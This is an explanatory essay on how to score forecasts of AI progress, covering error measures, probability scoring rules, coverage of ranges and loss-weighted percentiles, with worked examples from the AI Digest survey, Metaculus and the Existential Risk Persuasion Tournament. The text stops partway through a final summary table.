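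Correlation and MAE can disagree because correlation doesn't depend on the level or scale of the forecasts. If the outcomes are 10%, 30% and 50% and the forecasts are 50%, 70% and 90%, the correlation is a perfect 1, but every forecast is 40 points too high. Predicting the mean of 30% each time would miss by 13 points on average. The "no change" forecasts for the survey's benchmarks are a milder case. With the later scores, their correlation with the outcomes is 0.54, higher than the students', but they miss by 30 points on average.

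Forecasts with the right average can also lose to the mean by varying too much. Their mean squared error is s_f² + s_y² − 2r × s_f × s_y, where s_f and s_y are the standard deviations of the forecasts and outcomes and r is their correlation. Predicting the mean gives s_y². The forecasts are therefore better only if

s_f < 2r × s_y

With a correlation of 0.40, forecasts have a smaller RMSE than the mean only if their spread is less than 0.8 times that of the outcomes. Someone whose forecasts vary as much as the outcomes do will have a larger RMSE than the mean, despite having some idea of which tests are harder. The best spread is r × s_y, which makes the Mincer-Zarnowitz slope equal to 1. Even then, the RMSE is √(1 − r²) times that of the mean, a reduction of only 8%. So the students' 10% reduction in MAE is about as much as one could expect from a correlation of 0.40.

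## Scoring forecasts given as ranges or probabilities

A respondent who entered 40% for FrontierMath in the AI Digest survey probably thought 25% and 60% were possible too. The best single number to summarize these possibilities depends on how the scorer will measure the error. People who also give a range or a set of probabilities show how sure they were, and a scorer can check that confidence separately.

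### The best single number

Suppose a forecaster thinks that a company's revenue next year is equally likely to be $10 billion, $16 billion or $40 billion. The median is $16 billion and the mean is $22 billion. If the forecaster is right about the chances, the two numbers have these expected errors, in billions of dollars:

| Forecast | ME | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 16 | −6 | 10 | 14.3 |
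| Mean, 22 | 0 | 12 | 13.0 |

The median has the lower mean absolute error (MAE) and the mean has the lower RMSE. The same is true for any set of chances. Raising a forecast by one dollar adds a dollar to the absolute error if the outcome is lower and removes a dollar if it is higher. Raising it therefore helps as long as the outcome is more likely to be above the forecast than below it, which stops being true at the median. For squared errors,

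expected squared error = variance of the outcome + (forecast − mean outcome)²

The forecaster can't change the variance, so the best choice is the mean, which makes the second term zero.

A correct median can therefore look biased. Over many companies like this one, correct median forecasts would have a mean signed error (ME) of about −$6 billion, which would eventually be significant in a t-test. A sign test is a fairer check, because outcomes should fall above a correct median as often as below it. Log ratios also help with quantities such as revenue, because correct medians have an average log-ratio error of zero if the possible outcomes are symmetric around the median on a logarithmic scale.

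The best point forecast depends on the error measure used to score it (Kolassa, 2020, *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*). *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) gives the example of a quantity with a long upper tail and a mean of 2, for which the best forecast is 2 under squared error, 1.678 under absolute error and 0.693 under percentage error.

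The same preprint shows that the sum of the medians can differ from the median of the total. For two independent quantities of this kind, the medians sum to 3.356, but the median of the total is 3.672. If the two quantities have a correlation of about 0.78, the median of the total is 3.420. The mean of the total equals the sum of the means whatever the correlation. The survey asked for the combined revenue of three companies, so a respondent who added up a median for each company would probably have got a total somewhat below their own median for the combined revenue.

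A mismatch between the forecast and the error measure can reverse a ranking of forecasters. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared three forecasters. The "statistician" knows how the values are generated and forecasts each day's true mean. The "optimist" always forecasts 5, and the "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05.

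| Forecaster | Mean squared error | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 |

The pessimist has a slightly lower MAE than the statistician, who knows everything about the process except the random draw and forecasts the mean. The daily values are usually small and occasionally very large, so the mean is far above the median. If the statistician instead forecasts the median, which is 0.455 times the mean, the MAE falls to 0.86.

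Gneiting recommends that organisers either announce the error measure in advance, or ask for a specific quantity, such as the mean or median, and score forecasts with a measure that rewards it. The survey asked respondents for medians, so MAE suits its numerical questions better than RMSE.

### Coverage of the survey's ranges

Between a third and two-fifths of the respondents to each numerical question added an 80% range. Coverage is the share of ranges that contain the outcome. Epoch AI reports it for all seven questions:

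| Question | Valid ranges | Coverage | Difference from 80% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% | +6.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% | +7.0 |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% | −10.0 |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% | +5.8 |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% | −3.5 |
| Revenue | 111 | 57.7% | −22.3 |
| Public concern | 111 | 73.0% | −7.0 |

The average is 76.7%, which is 3.3 points below the target, but positive and negative differences partly cancel in that figure. The average absolute difference is 8.9 points. Taken at face value, the ranges were too wide on three questions and too narrow on the other four, with revenue by far the worst.

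Coverage doesn't always follow the accuracy of the median. The median forecast for Cybench missed by 20 points, yet 70% of the ranges contained the outcome. On FrontierMath, the median missed by only 0.7 points, but coverage was 6.5 points higher. Many people had answered that question before OpenAI announced o3, and their ranges were probably too low. For OSWorld, Epoch AI's appendix still uses the original outcome of 66.3%. Fewer ranges would probably contain the revised outcome, so the reported coverage may be too high.

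These percentages are shares of respondents who all faced the same outcome, not success rates over repeated trials. If all 111 people had given the same perfectly judged 80% range for revenue, there would have been an 80% chance that every range contained the actual revenue and a 20% chance that none did. Coverage of 57.7% therefore doesn't prove that the ranges were too narrow. It does mean that 42% of the people who gave a range considered the actual revenue unlikely, which is more informative than the error in the median alone.

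The usual test of coverage would hide this problem. *Error measures* describes a chi-squared test that compares the observed numbers of hits and misses with the expected ones:

χ² = (hits − expected hits)² / expected hits + (misses − expected misses)² / expected misses

For revenue, there were 64 hits and 47 misses, against an expected 88.8 and 22.2. The chi-squared statistic is 34.6, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. But the test assumes 111 independent outcomes, and all 111 forecasts were scored against the same outcome.

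Averaging over questions is better, but seven questions are too few. In the extreme case where everyone gives the same range on each question, the standard deviation of the average coverage is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 7), or 15 points. An average of 76.7% would then be consistent with true coverage of 65%, 80% or 90%. Individual records are no more conclusive, since someone whose 80% ranges are perfectly calibrated has a 21% chance of capturing all seven outcomes if the outcomes are independent.

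Coverage also doesn't show the direction of errors. To check for bias, a scorer can count the outcomes above the range separately from those below it. For 80% ranges, each group should contain about 10% of the outcomes. If 20% of the outcomes are above and none are below, coverage is exactly 80%, but the ranges are too low.

### Scoring the ends of a range

A forecaster can reach the right coverage without knowing anything. *Error measures* gives the trick: set enormous ranges four times out of five and a tiny one the fifth time, and the hit rate will be about 80%. The quantile loss, or pinball loss, prevents this by scoring each end of the range as a forecast of its own. The bottom of an 80% range is the 10% quantile, the value that the outcome has a 10% chance of falling below, and the top is the 90% quantile. For a forecast q of the quantile at level α and an outcome y,

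loss = α × (y − q) if y is at or above q

loss = (1 − α) × (q − y) if y is below q

At the 90% level, the loss per unit of error is nine times as large when the outcome is above the forecast as when it is below. Raising the forecast q by a dollar lowers the loss by α dollars if the outcome is higher and raises it by 1 − α dollars if the outcome is lower. These effects balance when the chance of a lower outcome is α, so forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting the quantile they actually believe. For the median, α is 0.5 and the loss is half the absolute error.

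Suppose someone's 80% range for the revenue question was $12 billion to $25 billion. The outcome was $30.4 billion, so the loss is 0.1 × 18.4 for the bottom and 0.9 × 5.4 for the top, or 6.7 in total. For any 80% range, the two losses add up to

a tenth of the width + the distance by which the outcome falls outside the range

Here that is 1.3 + 5.4 = 6.7. A range from $12 billion to $35 billion contains the outcome and has a loss of only 2.3. A range from $0 to $100 billion also contains it but has a loss of 10, which is higher than the loss for the range that missed. Pinball losses are in the same units as the outcome, so averaging them over revenue and benchmark scores raises the same difficulties as averaging ordinary errors.

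### Where outcomes fall in a forecast distribution

Metaculus asks for more than a range on numerical questions. Forecasters there draw a full probability distribution, which gives the chance that the outcome will be at or below any value. A scorer can then record where each outcome landed:

position = forecast probability of a value at or below the outcome

An outcome at the forecast median has a position of 0.5, and one with a position of 0.95 was higher than the forecaster thought likely. Positions have no units, so the scorer can pool questions about supercomputers, published papers and test scores without choosing a common scale.

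If the forecast distributions are right, the outcomes' positions within them spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about a tenth in each tenth of the scale. If most positions are above 0.5, the forecasts were biased low. If positions cluster near both 0 and 1, the distributions were too narrow, meaning the forecasts were overconfident. If they cluster around 0.5, the distributions were too wide, meaning the forecasts were underconfident.

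In his analysis of the Metaculus AI tournament, Prieto checked for an even spread with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between any value and the share of positions at or below it. Suppose five outcomes have positions of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. None is below 0.6, where an even spread would put 60% of them, so the gap is 0.6. The threshold for five outcomes at the 5% level is about 0.56, so the test rejects an even spread. Prieto's analysis had 69 outcomes, for which the threshold would be about 0.16 if they were independent.

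The test found no evidence of bias in the tournament as a whole, although forecasts were too low for benchmarks and too high for computing power and publications. Opposite biases can cancel out when categories are pooled. For example, if half of the positions are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 and the other half between 0 and 0.5, the pooled positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no test of them could detect the two biases. Prieto found the biases in the tournament by computing a confidence interval for the average position in each category.

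He also found that forecasts that were too high tended to be much too high. The outcome's position was more often below 0.1 than between 0.1 and 0.5, although the second case would be four times as common if the distributions were correct. People who overestimated progress had evidently given too little probability to disappointing results.

An even spread doesn't make forecasts useful, because someone who always gives the same broad distribution, copied from past outcomes, may get a perfectly even spread without distinguishing one question from another. Prieto therefore also reports log scores, which depend on how much probability the forecast placed at the outcome. About 70% of the tournament's forecasts had a positive score, which means they beat a flat distribution over the allowed values. The average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus, but he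 notes that the AI questions may have been harder.

### The Brier score

For a yes-or-no question, let p be the forecast probability and let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the average of

(p − o)²

so it is the mean squared error of the probabilities, and lower is better. Always answering 50% gives 0.25.

For example, the survey's median probabilities that OpenAI would report a higher risk level were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three levels. The squared errors are 0.16, 0.49 and 0.1225, and their average is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Two of the three forecasts were above 50%, but the large error on weapons raised the average. According to Epoch AI, many respondents did not expect models to give non-experts meaningful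 help with such weapons.

Absolute errors don't work for probabilities because they reward exaggeration. If a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance, answering 70% gives an expected absolute error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42, while answering 100% gives only 0.30. This follows from the result about medians, since the outcome is either 0 or 1, and the median is 1 if 1 is more likely. With the Brier score, the honest answer has an expected score of 0.21 and the exaggerated one 0.30. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if no other answer has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief.

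Even a forecaster who gives an event its exact probability p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.21 for an event with a 70% chance. Metaculus used this fact to defend its record after critics called its performance on yes-or-no questions about AI close to chance. Its community forecast, a median that gives recent predictions more weight, had a Brier score of 0.207 on 64 such questions. In a simulation where the community's probabilities were exactly right, the score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

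The simulation shows that the score doesn't prove poor judgement. The forecasts still weren't very informative, because a score of 0.207 is only 17% below what anyone can get by answering 50%, whether the reason is bad forecasting or hard questions. Metaculus was also evaluating its own forecasts. Its second forecast, which gives more weight to people with good records and moves the result away from 50%, scored better, at 0.182.

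### The continuous ranked probability score

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to numerical questions. A forecast distribution for a benchmark score implies a probability that the outcome will be at or below 1%, at or below 2%, and so on for every threshold. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores of all these implied forecasts:

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − H(x)]² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at or below x. H(x) is 0 when x is below the outcome and 1 otherwise.

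Suppose a forecaster gives equal chances to scores of 40% and 60%, and the outcome is 50%. F and H are both 0 below 40% and both 1 from 60% upwards. In between, F is 0.5 and H is either 0 or 1, so the squared difference is 0.25 across 20 points. The CRPS is 0.25 × 20, or 5 points. Being certain of 40% would have doubled the penalty to 10 points, because a forecast that puts all its probability on a single value has a CRPS equal to its absolute error. This lets the scorer compare people who gave single numbers with people who gave distributions. The CRPS also equals twice the average pinball loss over all quantiles.

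Dividing the 5 points by the 100-point scale gives 0.05, the average Brier score over all the thresholds. Metaculus rescaled its questions in this way. On 88 numerical questions about AI, the community forecast had an average CRPS of 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a flat distribution. The ratio is 0.56, compared with 0.83 for the yes-or-no questions, so the forecasts beat an uninformed guess by a larger proportion on the numerical questions. But a flat distribution is a weak baseline, and repeating the latest value might have been much harder to beat.

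CRPS and log scores can rank the same forecasts differently. On the numerical questions, the site's weighted forecast was only a little worse than the community's by CRPS (0.103 against 0.096) but clearly worse by log score. A Metaculus staff member explained that the log score penalizes overconfidence more heavily. It can fall without limit when a forecast puts almost no probability near the outcome, whereas the rescaled CRPS can't exceed 1.

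### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

To find out why a Brier score is good or bad, a scorer can group the forecasts by their stated probability. Let group k contain nₖ of the n forecasts, all with probability pₖ, and let oₖ be the share of events in the group that happened. Write ō for the share that happened overall. Then

Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty

calibration = sum of nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² / n

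resolution = sum of nₖ(oₖ − ō)² / n

uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

The calibration term penalizes stated probabilities that differ from the actual frequencies. The resolution term rewards separating events that happen from events that don't. The uncertainty term depends only on the events and is largest when half of them happen.

Suppose four hypothetical forecasters are asked about ten events, and five of the events happen. Each forecaster's probabilities average 50%, which matches the event rate exactly.

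| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Events that happened | Calibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% on all ten | 5 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Informed | 80% on five, 20% on five | 4 of 5, 1 of 5 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Overconfident | 100% on five, 0% on five | 4 of 5, 1 of 5 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Backwards | 80% on five, 20% on five | 1 of 5, 4 of 5 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

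The signed errors of the probabilities average to zero in every row, but the Brier scores range from 0.16 to 0.52. The cautious forecaster is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which questions are more likely to resolve yes. The backwards forecaster separates the questions as well as the informed one does, so its probabilities would be useful to a reader who knew to reverse them.

A non-zero mean error (ME) always increases the calibration penalty, because the penalty can't be smaller than the squared ME. For the three risk questions, the average probability was 51.7% and every event happened, so the ME is −48.3 points. Its square, 0.23, accounts for most of the Brier score of 0.26.

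Splitting the score requires many questions per group, because with only one in each, every event rate is 0% or 100% and even correct probabilities look badly calibrated. Scorers with few questions can fit a curve instead. Prieto did this for 23 yes-or-no questions from an earlier Metaculus series, using a measure where 1 means the right degree of confidence and higher values mean overconfidence. The estimate was 0.48, which suggests the forecasts were too close to 50%, but the 95% interval ran from 0.15 to 1.00.

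### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In a tournament held from June to October 2022, the probabilities people gave on AI benchmarks all missed in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent forecasting records) to predict threats to humanity and related short-term developments. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions that had outcomes by mid-2025.

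The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned to four AI results that occurred. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
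| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

For the three benchmarks, the figures are presumably the chance that forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. If so, they should be compared with 50%, not 100%, because a well-calibrated forecaster gives, on average, a 50% chance to a result at least as good as the one that occurs. All eight probabilities are below 50%, so both groups underestimated progress every time.

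If the four outcomes were independent, well-calibrated forecasters would average as low as the superforecasters did about 0.1% of the time, and as low as the experts did about 4% of the time. If the outcomes always moved together, these chances would be about 10% and 25%. The actual chances are somewhere in between, because two of the four results are in mathematics and all four benefited from the same general progress in language models. The evidence of bias is fairly strong for the superforecasters and weaker for the experts.

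Earlier forecasts had missed in the same direction. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), a post by a researcher who had commissioned predictions of benchmark scores, reports that the first results were far out in the upper tail of the forecast distributions. His benchmarks also included MATH and MMLU, so the two sets of misses partly reflect the same unexpected progress.

Unlike its AI forecasts, the tournament's climate technology forecasts overestimated progress. Direct capture of carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters forecast $4.50 and the experts $3.50. The superforecasters expected less progress than the experts in both fields, which made them less accurate on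 AI and more accurate on these two questions. Across all the short-term questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between the groups.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, "no change" and an extension of the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate. There was weak evidence that the medians beat "no change", but they did not beat the trend.

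## Matching the measure to the decision

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the AI Digest survey's forecasts have a mean signed error (ME) of −6.55 points and a mean absolute error (MAE) of 10.1 points, a third of the error from predicting no change. These are two of the survey's many scores, and few readers need them all. Someone asking whether AI is advancing faster than expected needs a different score from a security team, a developer choosing training data or a funder choosing a forecaster.

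### Judging whether progress is faster than expected

This question is about direction, so a scorer should use signed errors and keep the three groups separate, because a single average across them would not answer it. Benchmark scores finished an average of 6.55 points above the survey's forecasts, AI companies' revenue was 1.9 times its forecast, and public concern was less than a third of its forecast. Revenue therefore grew much faster than respondents expected, and public concern grew more slowly. Benchmark scores rose somewhat faster than expected, though four tasks are too few to rule out chance.

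The answer also depends on whose expectations the scorer uses. Benchmark progress in 2025 was slower than Ajeya Cotra expected but faster than the median respondent expected. Cotra recorded her forecasts on 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3, and later reviewed them on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and greatly underestimated revenue, forecasting about $17 billion when the outcome was about $30.5 billion. She notes that this reverses the usual view that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate how useful AI will be.

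A small signed error on some forecasts may not carry over to others that nobody has scored yet. Half of the survey's respondents expected machines to match humans at every cognitive task by 2030. AI Futures Project remarks that, since the forecasts were about right on benchmarks, this would "naively" suggest that AI is on track for 2030. It is right to add "naively". Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people can expect human-level AI to arrive late without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, because they may consider benchmarks a poor guide. Its example of such a disagreement is between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects human-level AI to take decades. If both would forecast the same benchmark scores, the outcomes can't show which of them is right about 2030.

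### Preparing for one dangerous capability

A team that defends computer networks needs the error on Cybench, the test of hacking skills, where the survey's forecast was 20 points too low. Both averages understate this error. If the team had known the ME and raised the forecast of 62% by 6.55 points, the forecast would still have been about 13 points below the outcome. Adding the MAE as a safety margin instead would have left it about 10 points below.

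A score of 62% means that about 15 of Cybench's 40 exercises remain unsolved. According to Cotra, Anthropic ran only 39 of them, and its Claude Opus 4.5 model solved 32, leaving 7 unsolved. The missing exercise matters little here, since including it would have put the score at either 80% or 82.5%.

For this team, a forecast that is too low probably costs more than one that is too high. Let each point of underestimation cost u and each point of overestimation cost o, and let F be the probability that the outcome is at or below the forecast. Raising the forecast by a point costs o if the outcome is lower, which has probability F, and saves u if the outcome is higher, which has probability 1 − F. The team should keep raising the forecast as long as

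u × (1 − F) > o × F

The two sides are equal when

F = u / (u + o)

If underestimating costs four times as much as overestimating, F is 4/5, so the best forecast is the 80th percentile. (These costs are five times the pinball loss for that percentile.)

Suppose the team accepts the survey's median of 62% and considers every score from 37% to 87% equally likely. The 80th percentile is then 77%. The table shows the average results the team should expect from three forecasts if the penalty is 4 for each point a forecast is too low and 1 for each point it is too high.

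| Forecast | Average shortfall (points) | Average excess (points) | Expected cost | ME | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% (median) | 6.25 | 6.25 | 31.25 | 0 | 12.5 |
| 77% (80th percentile) | 1 | 16 | 20 | +15 | 17 |
| 87% (highest possible) | 0 | 25 | 25 | +25 | 25 |

The forecast of 77% reduces the expected cost by more than a third, although its ME and MAE are worse than the median's. It is deliberately biased as a point forecast. Ranking forecasters by ME or MAE would penalize the one who gave this team the most useful number. It would be fairer to check whether, over many such forecasts, about a fifth of the outcomes fall above the forecast.

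The percentile depends on the cost ratio, which the team has to estimate. A ratio of 2 to 1 calls for the 67th percentile, and a ratio of 9 to 1 calls for the 90th, which is the top of an 80% range. The rule assumes that each extra point of shortfall does the same damage. If a shortfall of 20 points would do far more than twice the damage of one of 10 points, the team should choose a higher percentile.

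Forecasters can serve users with different costs for overestimates and underestimates by publishing several percentiles. For the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2026, Cotra gives a median of $110 billion, a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th percentile of $300 billion. A chip supplier that loses four times as much on each dollar of missed demand as on each dollar of unused capacity should plan for $300 billion, if it trusts her forecast. If the costs were reversed, it should plan for $60 billion.

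The 80th percentile of many people's median forecasts can't replace the 80th percentile of one person's forecast. If everyone's median forecast for Cybench were 62%, the 80th percentile of those medians would also be 62%, however unsure each person was.

Unequal losses also affect decisions based on probabilities. Suppose preparing unnecessarily causes a loss of 1 and failing to prepare for the event causes a loss of 4. If the event has probability p, the expected loss is 1 − p from preparing and 4p from not preparing, so preparing has the lower expected loss whenever p is above 20%.

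The survey's median probability that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was 30%. OpenAI did raise the level, so the forecast received a heavy penalty under the Brier score. But the same forecast would have led a government agency to prepare if it considered failing to prepare four times as bad as preparing needlessly, because such an agency should act at any probability above 20%. An agency that considered the two errors equally bad would have waited for 50%.

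If a model can cross a dangerous-capability threshold in either of two ways, the chance that it does is at least the chance of the likelier one, so a forecast that considers only one can be too low. OpenAI's threshold in this question could be met in two ways: by helping an expert develop a novel threat, or by giving anyone with basic training enough help to create a known kind. Epoch AI found that many respondents considered the first unlikely, and as far as its analyst knows they were right, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 seems to have met the second.

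### Choosing between training recipes

A developer comparing two recipes, meaning two choices of training data or model design, only needs to know which will produce the better model. Suppose the forecast for recipe A is higher than the forecast for recipe B by a gap g. Since each outcome equals the forecast minus its signed error,

actual gap = g − (error on A − error on B)

The developer chooses correctly as long as the error on A exceeds the error on B by less than g. If the forecasts are 60% and 55% and the outcomes are 40% and 36%, the errors are +20 and +19 percentage points. Both forecasts are far too high, but A is still the better recipe. The relevant measure is decision accuracy, the share of pairs that the forecasts put in the right order.

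A scaling law can make a large error without changing the order of the models it forecasts. In the law by Polo and colleagues, each family of models has its own efficiency at turning computing power into skills. The formula adds a constant for this efficiency, and a rising curve then converts the skills into a score. If the constant is wrong, the forecasts for a small and a large model of the same family will both be too high or both too low. This can't reverse their order, though it can reverse the order of models from different families. Polo and colleagues report an MAE, which suits another of their aims, helping developers decide whether a larger model is worth the investment.

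MAE is a poor measure of whether predictions rank items correctly. Park and colleagues had language models predict scores from written descriptions of tests, and also checked how often the predictions correctly showed which of two subsets of the same test was harder. The MAEs of GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B differed by only 4 to 5 points, but GPT-5 ordered the pairs correctly nearly 20 percentage points more often. It did better still on pairs whose actual scores were far apart. These pairs compare the difficulty of tests, so they are only indirect evidence about training recipes.

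Decision accuracy counts a mistake between two nearly identical recipes as heavily as one that loses many points. Suppose one method chooses correctly for nine pairs out of ten but loses 5 points on the tenth. Another chooses correctly for only seven pairs but loses 0.2 points on each of the other three. The first method loses 0.5 points per choice on average and the second 0.06. A developer who can estimate these losses should compare methods by their average loss. The size of the gap between two recipes also matters if one is more expensive, since a gain of half a point may not justify doubling the budget.

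### Choosing a forecaster or a method

Someone deciding whom to trust needs to know how large the misses were and how hard they were to avoid. The suitable measure is MAE for single numbers and a proper score, such as the Brier score, for probabilities, both taken relative to a baseline to account for difficulty. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the example of predicting sunrise, where a perfect record would impress nobody.

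Comparing forecasters on the same questions is better than adjusting for difficulty, but the forecasters also need to have had similar information. On the survey's leaderboard, Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project came 10th out of 413 and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st. Vollmer answered after OpenAI announced o3 and ranked 8th of the 275 people who did so, while Kokotajlo answered before the announcement and ranked 8th of 138. The overall ranking makes the difference between them look larger than it was.

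AI forecasters may also have been exposed to the answers already. ForecastBench, a benchmark that Epoch AI tracks, avoids this by using only questions about events whose outcomes are not yet known, and it compares the models with professional forecasters and the general public. Keeping the questions the same can also reveal small improvements. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of forecasting contests between bots and people, reports that recalibrating the bots' probabilities improved their Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

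### Six ways to extrapolate benchmark scores

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods of predicting the best score that AI models will reach. Two of the methods fit an S-shaped curve directly to scores, based on either a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. The other four first use the date or the computing power to predict a general measure of ability with a straight line, then convert that measure into a score with an S-shaped curve. The measure is either Elo, a rating based on which of two models' answers users prefer, or PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models.

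The researchers tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks, using an expanding window. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, then fitted it to the first three and predicted the fourth, so no method could use data from the future. They counted errors only for frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten. The table shows their RMSEs converted to percentage points.

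| Route to the score | Starting from computing power | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best method used release date and PC-1. Its lead over the method using release date and Elo is small, and the researchers warn that the errors are noisy because few models are at the frontier. The best method also depends on what a user wants to predict. In a separate test covering all the models, release date was the worst single predictor of a model's score, with an RMSE of 14.6 points, against 10.2 for computing power. Weak models are still released alongside strong ones, so release date is a better guide to the best score than to any particular model's score.

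Pimpale and colleagues used release date and Elo for their actual forecasts because nearly every leading model has a public Elo rating, while few companies disclose their computing power. They predicted January 2026 scores on three of the survey's benchmarks. The table compares their predictions with the survey's, measuring both against the survey's outcomes.

| Benchmark | Survey forecast | Survey error | Extrapolation | Extrapolation error |
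|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | +7.1 | 87% | +6.1 |
| Cybench | 62% | −20 | 66% | −16 |
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | −0.03 | 0.73 | −0.40 |

(The paper's list of contributions gives 85% for SWE-bench Verified, which would make the error +4.1.) The extrapolation was slightly more accurate than the survey on the first two benchmarks, though it had the advantage of appearing after the survey closed, and its errors had the same signs. It was much less accurate on RE-Bench, but the researchers had only METR's scores for that benchmark, from tests run with little effort to get the best out of the models. They warned that this forecast might be too low.

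Readers could not have learned from the RMSEs that the forecast for SWE-bench Verified might be too high. An RMSE of 9.5 points can come from forecasts that were all 9.5 points too high, all 9.5 points too low, or an even mixture of the two. A reader can infer only that the ME was no more than 9.5 points from zero.

Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too cautious, because most of their data came from models that did not reason at length before answering. The warning was correct for Cybench but wrong for SWE-bench Verified. A mean error (ME) from the backtests would have helped readers judge it, but only somewhat, because the six test benchmarks did not include programming agents and some test periods lasted only two months, while the forecasts extended nearly a year ahead.

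A forecast error can also look different when measured in time. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 90% around March 2026. Claude Mythos Preview had passed that by April, so the date was wrong by about a month at most. They expected RE-Bench scores to reach 1 around December 2026, but Gemini 3 Pro exceeded that before the end of 2025. For someone planning when to hire staff or change a safety policy, an error of a year matters more than an error of 0.40 on the RE-Bench scale.

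### Which published measures preserve direction

Many published evaluations of capability forecasts have the same limitation as the backtests. The table lists the main measures researchers report and whether a reader can tell from each if the forecasts were too high or too low.

| Work | Measure | Does it preserve direction? |
|---|---|---|
| Gadre and colleagues | Relative error, without signs | No |
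| Polo and colleagues | MAE, averaged over families of models | No |
| Park and colleagues | MAE, correlation and pairwise accuracy | No |
| Pimpale and colleagues | RMSE in backtests | No |
| AI Futures Project | Pace of progress | Yes |
| Metaculus | Average Brier score and CRPS | No |
| Epoch AI | Forecasts beside outcomes | Yes |

For a single prediction, the pace of progress shows the direction of the error, because a reader can calculate the signed error from the pace, the forecast and the starting value. Averaging the pace across predictions loses that information, because fast and slow predictions offset each other.

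A Brier score for a single question also preserves the direction of the error if the reader knows the outcome. A score of 0.49 on an event that happened means the forecast was 30%. Averaging the scores over several questions loses this information.

Researchers who test a method on past data tend to publish only the size of its errors, perhaps because they mainly want to rank methods. Adding the mean error would take one more column. Publishing every forecast beside its outcome is better still, because readers can then calculate whichever measure their decision requires.

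### A reporting table for the 2025 survey

The first part of such a report gives each task its own row. The ratios compare the survey's errors with those of a forecast of no change, using the scores available after o3 for SWE-bench Verified, FrontierMath and RE-Bench. Coverage is calculated for the respondents' 80% ranges.

| Task | Signed error | Ratio to "no change" | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
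| SWE-bench Verified | +7.1 points | 0.77 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | −20 points | 0.43 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | −12.6 points | 0.26 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | −0.7 points | 0.04 | 76.5% |
| RE-Bench | −0.03 | 0.06 | 86.6% |
| Revenue | −$14.4 billion | 0.56 | 57.7% |
| Public concern | +1.375 points | 7.9 | 73.0% |

The coverage for OSWorld uses the original outcome of 66.3% and may be too high.

Public concern is the only question on which a forecast of "no change" beat the survey. Gallup's figure averaged 0.45% from March to December 2024, so repeating that average would have missed the outcome of 0.625% by less than 0.2 points. Using the September to December average of 0.38% instead would reduce the ratio of the survey's error to the "no change" error from 7.9 to 5.6. Epoch AI suspects that many people simply chose a round number such as 1% or 2%.

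The second part summarizes the four tasks that share a unit.

| Measure | Four benchmarks with percentage scores |
|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 4 |
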